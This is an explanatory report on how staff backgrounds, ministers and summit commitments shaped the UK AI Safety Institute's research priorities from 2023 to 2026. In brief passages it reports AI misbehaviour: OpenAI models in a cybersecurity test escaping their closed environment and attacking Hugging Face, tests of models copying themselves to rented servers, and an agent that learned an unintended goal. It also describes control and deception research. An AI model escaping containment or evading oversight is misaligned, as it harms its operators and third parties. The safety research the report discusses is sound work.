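# Staff backgrounds and research priorities at the UK AI Safety Institute

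## The institute, its priorities and three explanations for them

The UK AI Safety Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) and study how they could cause serious harm. It opened in November 2023 and changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (both names shorten to AISI). Most of its work concerns the use of AI in chemical, biological and cyber attacks, the ability of AI systems to act for long periods without human help and, increasingly, ways of making those systems do what people intend. It has done little work on biased decisions, discrimination or invasions of privacy, which AI systems already cause.

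Many of the institute's first researchers came from AI companies and from organisations that worry about a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and they may have steered the institute towards their own concerns. Prime ministers and technology secretaries also set priorities for it. At a series of international AI summits from 2023 onwards, governments and companies made promises that somebody then had to carry out. It is an open question which of these influences best explains what the institute chose to study between April 2023 and December 2026, and the answer may differ from one choice to another.

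### A government laboratory without legal powers

The organisation has changed its name three times and its department once:

- April 2023: the government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- September 2023: the taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: the AI Safety Institute succeeds the taskforce, with a launch at the Bletchley Park summit.
- February 2025: the institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
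- July 2026: the institute leaves the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the Cabinet Office.

The institute last moved after Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT in his first week. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for the institute. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) places it more specifically under a new unit that serves the prime minister directly. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce.

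The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and other teams for policy, operations and strategy. It can award more than £15 million in research grants and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It will receive another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

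The institute has no legal authority over the companies whose models it tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. On the institute's first anniversary, its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing by defining its role in an act of Parliament. Two years later, the committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

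The institute has not always had access to new models. In 2024 a different Commons committee complained that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what companies had agreed at Bletchley (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The interruption lasted 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A clause tabled in October 2026 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

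Dependence on companies limits which models the institute can test and when. It explains much less about which dangers the researchers look for, since the access that lets them test for hacking ability would also let them test for racial bias.

### The risks it studies and the risks it leaves to others

Ilott and Leung describe three kinds of evaluation, the institute's word for a systematic test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In automated benchmarks, a computer asks a model hundreds of questions to get a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model in depth through realistic scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, researchers give some people, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, an AI model and measure whether it helps them get further with a potentially harmful task. The institute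 tested 16 models in its first year. In 2026, CEPA, a Washington think tank, put the total at more than 30.

Chemical and biological misuse is the use of AI to help make or spread poisons or disease. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users get help with developing biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all. These weaknesses were in the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from assisting with harmful requests. Uplift studies are meant to settle a separate question, which is whether the answers those safeguards block would have enabled a novice to make a working weapon.

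Cyber misuse is the use of AI to break into or damage computer systems. In 2026 the American company Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave the institute access. Within a week the institute published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, by the institute's own measurements, the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above that trend.

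Autonomous capability is an AI system's ability to carry out long tasks without human help. The institute's researchers are particularly interested in whether a system could do AI research by itself or copy itself onto other computers. To test for self-copying, they might give a model money and an internet connection and see whether it can rent a server and install a working copy of itself there.

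Loss of control is a different kind of risk because the system itself acts against its operators' wishes, and no human wrongdoer need be involved. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defines it as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. In a small-scale example from the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The institute addresses this danger through research on alignment and on what it calls control. Alignment research aims to make systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, while control research looks for ways to supervise a system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned.

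Critics say the institute neglects other harms, including bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A system is biased, in this sense, when it makes more errors about some groups of people than about others. The standard example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Such errors lead to discrimination when somebody acts on them, as when an employer screens job applicants with software that marks women down. A language model can breach privacy by repeating personal details from its training text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted real people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2.

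The government's reply to the charge of neglect is that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, under laws that already cover data protection and equality. Baroness Lloyd of Effra said this in October 2025, answering a question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). On this view, the institute takes on the most serious emerging risks because no other public body is equipped for them. This division of labour is reasonable, but the reply does not show who decided on it, or whether they had these reasons in mind at the time.

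The institute's concerns can include present harms as well as future ones, provided that ministers regard them as crime or a matter of security, but they exclude unfair treatment by a bank or an employer. Explaining the institute's new name to a committee chair, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, listed fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns (Kyle, 2025), and criminals already use AI for both. Dodds, a Labour MP, objects in the speech *Artificial Intelligence* that testing before release did not stop Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images.

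### Two research communities

Researchers who study bias in AI and those who study catastrophic risks from it seldom have the same training or employers, mainly because the two problems require different evidence. Finding out whether a welfare agency's software treats claimants unfairly requires records of the software's decisions, some knowledge of equality law and an understanding of how officials use the software. Lawyers, sociologists, statisticians and computer scientists who specialise in fairness have these skills. They tend to work in universities or civil society organisations such as the AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London.

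Testing whether the next frontier model could help to design a pathogen or resist being switched off requires access to the model, a lot of computing power and people who know how companies build such systems. Most of those people work for the companies. Others work for non-profit organisations and small firms formed to work on the problem. Among these, CEPA mentions METR in Berkeley, which tests whether models can replicate themselves, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Charitable funders who fear a catastrophe have paid for much of this work, and the researchers, charities and funders together are usually called the AI safety community. Philosophers and mathematicians were prominent in it early on, when no system was capable enough to test.

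The separation is partial. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called the AI Safety Institute's work world-leading. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the safety institute's new partnership with military scientists, partly on the grounds that frontier models have inherent cyber vulnerabilities and so endanger national security themselves. But an organisation that recruits almost wholly from one community will know much more about the problems that community studies, whatever its staff believe.

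### Three explanations

The first explanation is that staff backgrounds determined the institute's research priorities. On this account, researchers arrived already convinced of which dangers were gravest and used their freedom inside the institute to work on those. If so, new lines of research should begin after the people who specialise in them arrive and shrink when those people leave, even if the ministers stay the same. The programme should also include subjects that mattered little to politicians at the time but a good deal to the AI safety community, with alignment the obvious candidate.

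The second explanation is ministerial direction, meaning that the prime minister or the technology secretary chose the priorities and the staff carried them out. If so, we would expect the programme to change to suit a new minister's politics when a minister or government changes while the researchers stay the same.

The third explanation is that the institute studied what governments and companies had agreed to study. Ilott and Leung write that 28 international partners agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable protections. The agreed text named help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. If such commitments determined the institute's research programme, its topics should match the summit texts and come after them. Ten equivalent institutes existed elsewhere by late 2024, and those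 whose governments had signed the same texts should also have similar priorities, even if their staff were quite different.

The staff explanation has a precedent in political science. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share values, an account of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. Haas argued that governments turn to such networks when a problem is technical and its consequences uncertain, and that a network's influence lasts longer if its members take posts in the administration. Unlike an interest group, he argued, these experts should withdraw from the debate when faced with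 evidence against their causal beliefs.

In Haas's account, experts can gain influence by advising a government or by working for it, but only employment shows up in an institute's staff list. A network could persuade a prime minister before the government hired any of its members. The prime minister would then formally make the decision, and the backgrounds of later recruits would have nothing to do with it.

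### Telling them apart

Three tests help to separate the explanations. One is the order of events. A cause has to come before its effect, so a priority that ministers announced in June cannot be the work of a researcher who had no contact with the government until September. But public dates can mislead, because staff may have advised ministers privately before an announcement. Institute staff had privately briefed Prime Minister Burnham before he declared on 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI systems, so the date of his declaration doesn't show that he set the direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that he drew on conversations with the institute and asked it to publish its briefing letter. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026),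 the institute warned in that letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

Another test is to look for times when only one of the possible causes changed, such as when a new technology secretary inherits the same researchers and summit commitments, or when a senior scientist leaves under an unchanged government. These comparisons are stronger evidence than dates alone, but clean cases are rare because other things usually change at the same time. For example, when models become much better at hacking, researchers, ministers and summit delegates will all want more work on cyber attacks, so growth in that work is little evidence of which group set the priorities.

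The third test is to look for subjects the institute studied that nobody outside it had requested. If a subject appears in its programme but in no ministerial speech, ministerial letter or summit text, the staff are the most likely source. But ministers can make requests in private, so a subject's absence from the public record is only suggestive. A subject that does appear in a summit text may still have started with the staff, since Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, and Ilott and Leung write that "we secured" the companies' promises at Seoul.

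All three tests have a selection problem. Suppose ministers decide on their own to investigate AI-assisted biological weapons. They will hire people who know about biological weapons and AI. An observer who later compares the staff list with the research programme will find a close match and may conclude that the staff chose the programme, even though ministers chose it first and hired staff to suit it. Applicants also select themselves. The AI Security Institute tells candidates that "mission-first owners" thrive there, and its recruitment page quotes Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, praising colleagues "focused on making AI and AGI go well". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Someone interested mainly in discrimination in welfare systems is unlikely to apply.

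Career history is only a rough guide to belief. An engineer from Google DeepMind may have joined that company for its computing power, or because few other employers teach the skills that the institute needs. CEPA suggests that the institute also hired from the leading companies because this helped to win their trust. That would be reason enough for a body with no power to demand access. Counting staff by former employer therefore cannot settle the question. Better evidence comes from staff who were in post before a priority existed and can be shown to have argued for it, and from priorities that were already fixed when the specialists arrived.

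## April to August 2023: the taskforce turns to safety before most researchers arrive

In April 2023 ministers gave a new taskforce £100 million to help Britain build AI models and use them in public services. By mid-June its main task was to research the dangers of AI. The technology department then employed only one frontier AI researcher, so the specialists the taskforce recruited later cannot have caused the change. But a few advisers were already in place, and ministers were hearing from the heads of the leading AI companies.

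### Two announcements, eight weeks apart

The Foundation Model Taskforce was named after foundation models, AI systems such as those behind ChatGPT, which developers train on huge amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, set out its purpose on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The taskforce would spend the initial £100 million on infrastructure for these models and on buying them for public services, with the first pilots starting within six months. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities, meaning technology that it owned or controlled. They hoped that widespread use of AI would raise productivity, speed up medical diagnosis and save teachers time.

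This was close to the advice of the AI Council, a panel of outside experts. In a briefing that month, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) urged the government to build national capability before the gap with the big technology companies grew too wide. They wanted it to serve seven purposes, including economic growth, public sector adoption, national security and rigorous testing of what models could and could not do. The harms they listed included biased output, false information, job losses and privacy breaches.

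The April plan already included safety. Donelan said that the most valuable capability Britain could develop was in the "safety and reliability" of AI systems, and that the taskforce would prioritise this. Her reason was that businesses and the public would then trust the technology enough to adopt it.

On 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said that a key focus for the coming months would be safety research ahead of an international summit. The taskforce would look at AI's risks and help to develop international "guardrails", such as shared safety and security standards. Ministers still talked about growth and better public services, but they no longer used the word "sovereign" or mentioned pilots and procurement.

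Hogarth, the new chair, went further than the ministers. He appealed on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch, and said the taskforce had "£100m to spend on AI safety", which was the entire budget announced in April.

The taskforce's priorities changed order in June, but it kept its original April mission for some months. In September, Donelan still gave it three jobs in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023): researching safety, strengthening British AI capability and developing uses for frontier models in the public sector. The government split up these jobs when it created the institute in November. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that safety research and evaluation went to the institute, while the other two jobs stayed with officials in DSIT.

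### From the Downing Street meeting to Hogarth's appointment

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street, along with Chloe Smith, who was covering Donelan's maternity leave as technology secretary. According to their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The three executives agreed to work with the taskforce on better public services. The government added that the taskforce would also advance approaches to AI safety, so at this point it had two missions and neither clearly took priority.

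TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), drawing partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November and persuaded each of them to let the taskforce test new models before release. If this account is right, the main elements of the turn to safety were in place by 24 May, two weeks before the public heard of a summit and more than three weeks before Hogarth became chair.

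The declaration appears to be a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May. That was six days after the meeting, which is hard to reconcile with TIME's account. The signatories, including all three company heads, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sunak may have seen the text before publication, or TIME's informants may have conflated two conversations. In either case, ministers had already discussed existential risk with the companies, so the published statement did not put it on the government's agenda, though it may have strengthened the case for what ministers did next.

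The government was still thinking about growth. On 2 June it published *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*, an account of a meeting between Smith and the AI industry. Sixteen of the twenty people present came from companies, including Palantir, Graphcore and Stability AI. The group discussed the risks of AI, but also access to data, regional centres of expertise and finance for small firms.

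Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before a meeting with President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cites the previous week's warning by dozens of experts that AI could endanger humanity. On 12 June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies had promised "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

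According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what that promise meant. Officials asked the companies for model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. The companies considered the weights their most valuable property and refused. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked for the weights. Sunak had obtained access to the models before the government had a team to use it, and the request for weights suggests that experienced testers had not drawn up the plan.

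### The advisers already in place

Nitarshan Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher. He had worked at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and in April 2023 he paused a doctorate at Cambridge after Donelan recruited him as an adviser. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* credits him with co-founding the institute and co-creating both the summit and Britain's supercomputing programme. The supercomputing programme was part of the campaign for national capability, so his work covered both of the taskforce's missions.

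When Rajkumar left in August 2024, he said he had spent two years creating the institute, the summit and more, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Two years would mean that he started in 2022, about eight months before the date Hogarth gives, which fits UKTN's report that he had advised the department's predecessor. An earlier start would make it more likely that he contributed to the April plan as well as the turn away from it.

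Matt Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state research funder. By March 2023 he was advising the government on the taskforce, and the April announcement confirmed him as its adviser until it had a chair. According to a TIME profile, he helped design the taskforce.

On 24 March, a month before the £100 million announcement, Clifford described his initial brief to Warnock (2023) in *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF’s Matt Clifford*. Ministers had asked him whether Britain should own any AI capability or infrastructure rather than just have access to it. He thought it would be very unusual for a government to build a rival to OpenAI. He suggested that it might instead fund alignment research, which the market undersupplied, and that the public sector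 might be a good first customer for the resulting models. Clifford was proposing safety research as a way to carry out the national capability mission, which makes the June announcement look less like a reversal.

By early June he was also warning about deliberate misuse. The IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns* reports that he told TalkTV people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. He objected that headlines saying AI could kill many people within two years did not reflect his views.

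Henry de Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI. According to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, he led Britain's AI strategy from Downing Street in 2023 and 2024, including the establishment of the institute and the Bletchley summit. He became the institute's director in 2026. Trendall (2026) writes in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that he had earlier advised Michael Gove on education, served as digital director of the Vote Leave campaign and founded a company that helped households save on bills.

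Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that soon after arriving in Downing Street, de Zoete went to see Simon Case, the head of the civil service. He told Case that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. He then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Dunn relies mainly on unnamed officials and dates de Zoete's arrival to 2022, a year earlier than the official biography does. De Zoete had been on the Cabinet Office's board since 2020, which may explain the discrepancy.

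Ministers also heard from people outside government. According to Dunn, Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's own voice in early 2023. Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, warned a Cabinet Office minister about "superintelligence", or AI far more capable than people.

Hogarth had the clearest public position of anyone the government appointed. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April 2023 he warned in a Financial Times essay, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", that companies were competing to build systems that could escape human control and perhaps destroy humanity. He had earlier written "AI Nationalism", an essay that Clifford had praised to Warnock while arguing that countries that do not make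 AI end up taking AI made by others. Ministers could have picked him for either mission, but they stressed safety when they appointed him. They also required him to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

### How they explained the change

Clifford gave MPs a detailed explanation a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said Sunak had seen the summer of 2023 as the calm before the storm. OpenAI was rumoured to have spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, then its most advanced model, and Clifford expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024. Neither the companies nor the government could predict what those models would be able to do, and almost anybody would be able to use them.

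He credited Sunak again in a 2024 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that much of what happened in 2023 resulted from the prime minister's belief that there was "a limited window of time to act". He added that DeepMind's presence in London had mattered because it gave politicians access to Hassabis. His account is consistent with Dunn's reporting and implies that the companies helped form Sunak's view. Hogarth also attributed the mission to the prime minister, on his appointment and in the September progress report.

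Ministers said less about the reasons for the shift. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords inquiry into large language models, asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, about it. According to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he acknowledged the shift and said the government's March white paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, in tone if not in substance. Since then, he said, the taskforce and the summit had taken up so much effort that the government had naturally talked mostly about safety. He did not explain in this answer why ministers had directed so much effort to safety.

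Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official at the same hearing, said the AI Council and other experts had been instrumental in the taskforce's creation. The council's April briefing supports her claim, but it does little to explain why, in June, the government moved away from the council's emphasis on growth and adoption. Ministers had disbanded the council by the time of the hearing. Camrose said its members' terms had ended and that a body built around quarterly meetings was too slow for AI.

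All these witnesses had reasons to present the decision favourably. Sunak's later recollections would need particular care, because in 2025 he sought official advice on becoming a paid adviser to one of the three companies (Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, *Business appointment application*, 2025).

Dunn gives a less flattering explanation, that Sunak could do little except bring other countries and companies together to talk, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and Britain had no leading model of its own. This helps explain the appeal of a summit, but Britain was just as dependent on American companies in April, when Sunak responded by promising sovereign capability.

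### Advice and recruitment

The order of events weakens the simplest version of the staff explanation, in which researchers' backgrounds set the taskforce's priorities. Sunak had announced the summit and the access agreement before Hogarth took up his post, and Hogarth recruited nearly all the researchers after that. Career officials did the groundwork. Sam Cannicott's team in the Office for AI was setting up the taskforce, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*. The taskforce's head of safety, Nate Burnikell, had previously worked on Covid-19, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, which does not give the date he took the job.

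Rajkumar is the exception, because he had the relevant research background and was in government before the change. Hogarth and Clifford both later praised his contribution. But he was one person, and Donelan had brought him in, so a minister was already interested in frontier AI before his appointment. Whatever influence he had in these weeks was as an adviser to a minister, and he did not yet have a research team whose programme he could shape.

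Advice is a much more likely explanation for the taskforce's turn to safety than recruitment. Clifford raised alignment research in March, and de Zoete put officials in touch with companies that were worried about their own models. Neither man had worked as an AI safety researcher. Their careers would probably have suggested a focus on start-ups and growth, but both were familiar with the safety community's ideas. Clifford told ChinaTalk that when he visited Beijing before the summit, his hosts' list of AI risks closely resembled one from an effective altruism forum, which he could have noticed only if he already knew such lists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI.

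Peter Haas described this situation, in which experts persuade a government before it employs them. Sunak still chose which advice should come first, as he was also receiving advice from the AI Council and hearing from companies that wanted help to grow. The change of technology secretary probably mattered little, since Donelan had already spoken of prioritising safety in April and supported the safety programme after her return. Summit commitments cannot explain the decision either, because no AI safety summit had taken place. G7 leaders had discussed AI in May, but a summit on safety was Britain's idea. Once Sunak had announced it, the taskforce had a deadline and an obvious subject.

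Hogarth's appointment is best read as a result of the turn to safety, which it then reinforced. Ministers chose a chair who had already publicly expressed alarm about advanced AI, and gave him authority to make decisions quickly. His appeal for safety researchers then reached the people most likely to share his concerns. From June onwards, staff backgrounds could therefore begin to affect the programme, as they could not have done in May.

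The taskforce's focus on safety still left much undecided. It could have worked on biased software, for example, and Clifford told MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk. In early June the government said that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". By late August, when the UK government published *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, the subject was safety "at the frontier of AI technology". The focus narrowed after Hogarth arrived and while he was hiring, so he and his first recruits may have contributed to the change. However, Sunak and his advisers were planning the summit over the same weeks, and the announcements alone are not enough to distinguish their influence from his.

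The public accounts also do not show what Rajkumar, Clifford or de Zoete recommended to ministers in May, or when anyone first approached Hogarth. If ministers consulted him soon after his April essay, he may have influenced the policy he was later appointed to carry out.

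## September to November 2023: the first recruits, the Bletchley summit and the founding paper

The taskforce hired its first researchers mainly from AI companies, universities and the AI safety community, but it also hired three people to work on social harms. In November 2023 it demonstrated biased AI models at the Bletchley summit, although the organisers had put bias outside the summit's focus. Ministers then made the taskforce a permanent institute and told it to test frontier models before release. They listed bias among the things it would probably test for, but did not decide how much effort bias deserved.

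### The first research team

Hogarth recalls in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that he and Nitarshan Rajkumar were already hiring in July. He told peers in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) that by 12 September the taskforce had ten people with frontier expertise, from PhD level to professors.

The Frontier AI Taskforce had named two academics five days earlier. Yarin Gal, its first research director, led a machine-learning group at Oxford and kept his university post. He was known for research on uncertainty. In 2016 he and Zoubin Ghahramani found a practical way to estimate how reliable a neural network's answers are.

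David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, led a group working on deep learning and alignment. In 2022 he and his colleagues studied a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, so it had learned a different goal from the intended one. The news site BusinessCloud describes Krueger's role at the taskforce as consultative. He advised the taskforce while it was deciding what to research before the summit.

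Jade Leung arrived in October from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing artificial general intelligence, including regulation, international agreements and safety procedures for future models. Her Oxford doctorate was also on AI governance. *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that she took a big pay cut to become the institute's chief technology officer. Her appointment shows that the taskforce did not hire only people who build or test models.

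The taskforce did not name its other early researchers, but it listed five of the places they had worked. Two were companies, DeepMind and Microsoft. The other three belonged to the AI safety community:

- Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, studies how to supervise AI systems that may be trying to deceive their supervisors.
- The Center for AI Safety had published the May statement on the risk of extinction.
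- The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, works on systems that defer to what people want.

The taskforce did not say how many people came from each employer, so these researchers may have been most of the team or only a few of its members.

Oliver Ilott, the taskforce's director, by contrast, came from government. He had run the prime minister's domestic private office, and before that had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and worked on Brexit. Sunak released him to lead the taskforce's civil servants. Downing Street was therefore closely connected to the taskforce's management as well as its chair.

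Recruitment depended partly on personal networks. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote that AI researchers there had been "telling their network to join". The government could not match AI companies' pay, which he put at ten times its own offers, so he appealed to candidates' sense of mission. The trade magazine Computer Weekly quotes an advertisement for engineers who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". That description could also fit people worried about discrimination, but they were less likely to know the people passing the advertisement on.

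Ministers wanted recruits of this kind. In December Donelan told MPs that the government had "packed the benches" with experts from industry because no country fully understood the risks, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Ministers were therefore partly responsible for any later match between the institute's programme and its researchers' backgrounds.

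### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress by its researchers' combined years of frontier AI experience. The total was 3 years in June, all of them Rajkumar's, and 50 by early September. On 30 October the taskforce reported a total of 150 and said it had tripled the "capacity of our research team". Three months later, when the total had reached 168, Hogarth called it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

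The September team of ten had 50 years of "frontier AI experience" between them. The progress reports do not explain which years count, but on a plain reading of the phrase, hiring one of four imaginary candidates would change the total as follows.

| Candidate | Years in the profession | Years of frontier AI experience | New team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model researcher | 5 | 5 | 55 |
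| Discrimination barrister | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Sociologist who studies welfare software | 12 | 0 | 50 |
| Microbiologist who studies dangerous viruses | 15 | 0 | 50 |

The barrister has four times as much professional experience as the language-model researcher but adds nothing to the total. Hiring the barrister would lower the team's average from 5 years to about 4.5, so a manager who wanted to raise the figure would choose the researcher.

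But the measure counts experience in one profession, whichever risks that experience concerned. Five years spent studying bias in language models would add as much as five years spent studying their bioweapons risks. Neither a microbiologist nor a barrister would add anything, yet the taskforce found experts on biology and cyber attacks through partner organisations and an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The measure can help explain why the staff included few lawyers and sociologists, but not why the taskforce made up for some gaps in its expertise sooner than others.

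Hogarth's appearance before the Lords committee on 12 September is better evidence on that. Baroness Harding pointed out that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She reminded him that Mary Warnock, who had led Britain's inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Later she told him he seemed to be building a "single-discipline task force".

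Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for 11 weeks, and said he had started to combine AI and national security expertise. He said security was also relevant to ordinary life, citing the WannaCry attack, which had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. He called the order of work "a sequencing challenge" and told Harding, "We have chosen to prioritise the national security risks up front". The taskforce would build capacity in other areas at the same time.

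Hogarth said Sunak had told him to quickly recruit a research team that could help the government decide on "appropriate guardrails". The instruction, as he reported it, did not include a ranking of risks. He said people in the "frontier community" had started to point to dangers in cybersecurity and biology, and others were giving briefings on national security. By his account, then, experts, some of them from the industry, helped decide which risks came first. He also linked that order to the summit, where he, and possibly Sunak, wanted to deliver on the prime minister's mandate.

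Another witness at the hearing, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, accepted that security was a current issue but wondered why the Ministry of Defence wasn't doing this work. He had chaired a group that gave ideas to the taskforce on the department's behalf. The group had no proposal on defence and had considered, among other things, AI for government call centres. The taskforce did not prioritise the group's suggestions.

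### Three recruits for social harms

The taskforce had taken a step towards studying other harms before Harding complained. On 7 September it announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang would join on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. They had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public more say over new technology. The non-profit had worked with Anthropic on an experiment in which members of the public helped write the principles for a chatbot.

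Siddarth and Huang specialised more in public participation than in discrimination. Huang had also worked at DeepMind, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*, and later joined Anthropic's societal impacts team. The taskforce had recruited her to study AI's effects on society, but sorting its staff by previous employer could easily put her among the industry recruits.

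On 30 October the taskforce announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. In 2021 that team confirmed that Twitter's photo-cropping software was biased, favouring white people over black people and women over men. By 2023 Chowdhury was running Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. That summer she led work on a public test of language models at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, where participants sent hundreds of thousands of messages to try to make the models misbehave.

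At the taskforce, she was to develop "safety infrastructure" and the evaluation of societal impacts. Hogarth later said he had announced her as a research director, which would have given her the same rank as Gal. This senior appointment came seven weeks after Harding's criticism, though Hogarth did not publicly connect the two.

The secondments had more visible results than Chowdhury's appointment. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024*, the organisation founded two teams at the institute, Societal Impacts and AI and Democracy, and co-led work on anthropomorphism, people's tendency to treat AI systems as human. When Hogarth announced in February 2024 that Chowdhury would not be staying, he thanked her for her support and advice but mentioned no study or test she had produced.

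All three may have contributed to the research on bias that the taskforce took to Bletchley, but the institute's published summary does not name the researchers.

### Bias in the plans for the summit

The government had published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, three days before it announced Gal and Krueger. They were to understand the risks of frontier AI, cooperate on its safety, decide what companies should do, find areas for joint research and show what safe AI could achieve. Krueger had probably begun work by then, because Hogarth thanked him the following February for six months' help. But Sunak had announced the summit in June, and his representatives, Matt Clifford and the diplomat Jonathan Black, were leading the preparations.

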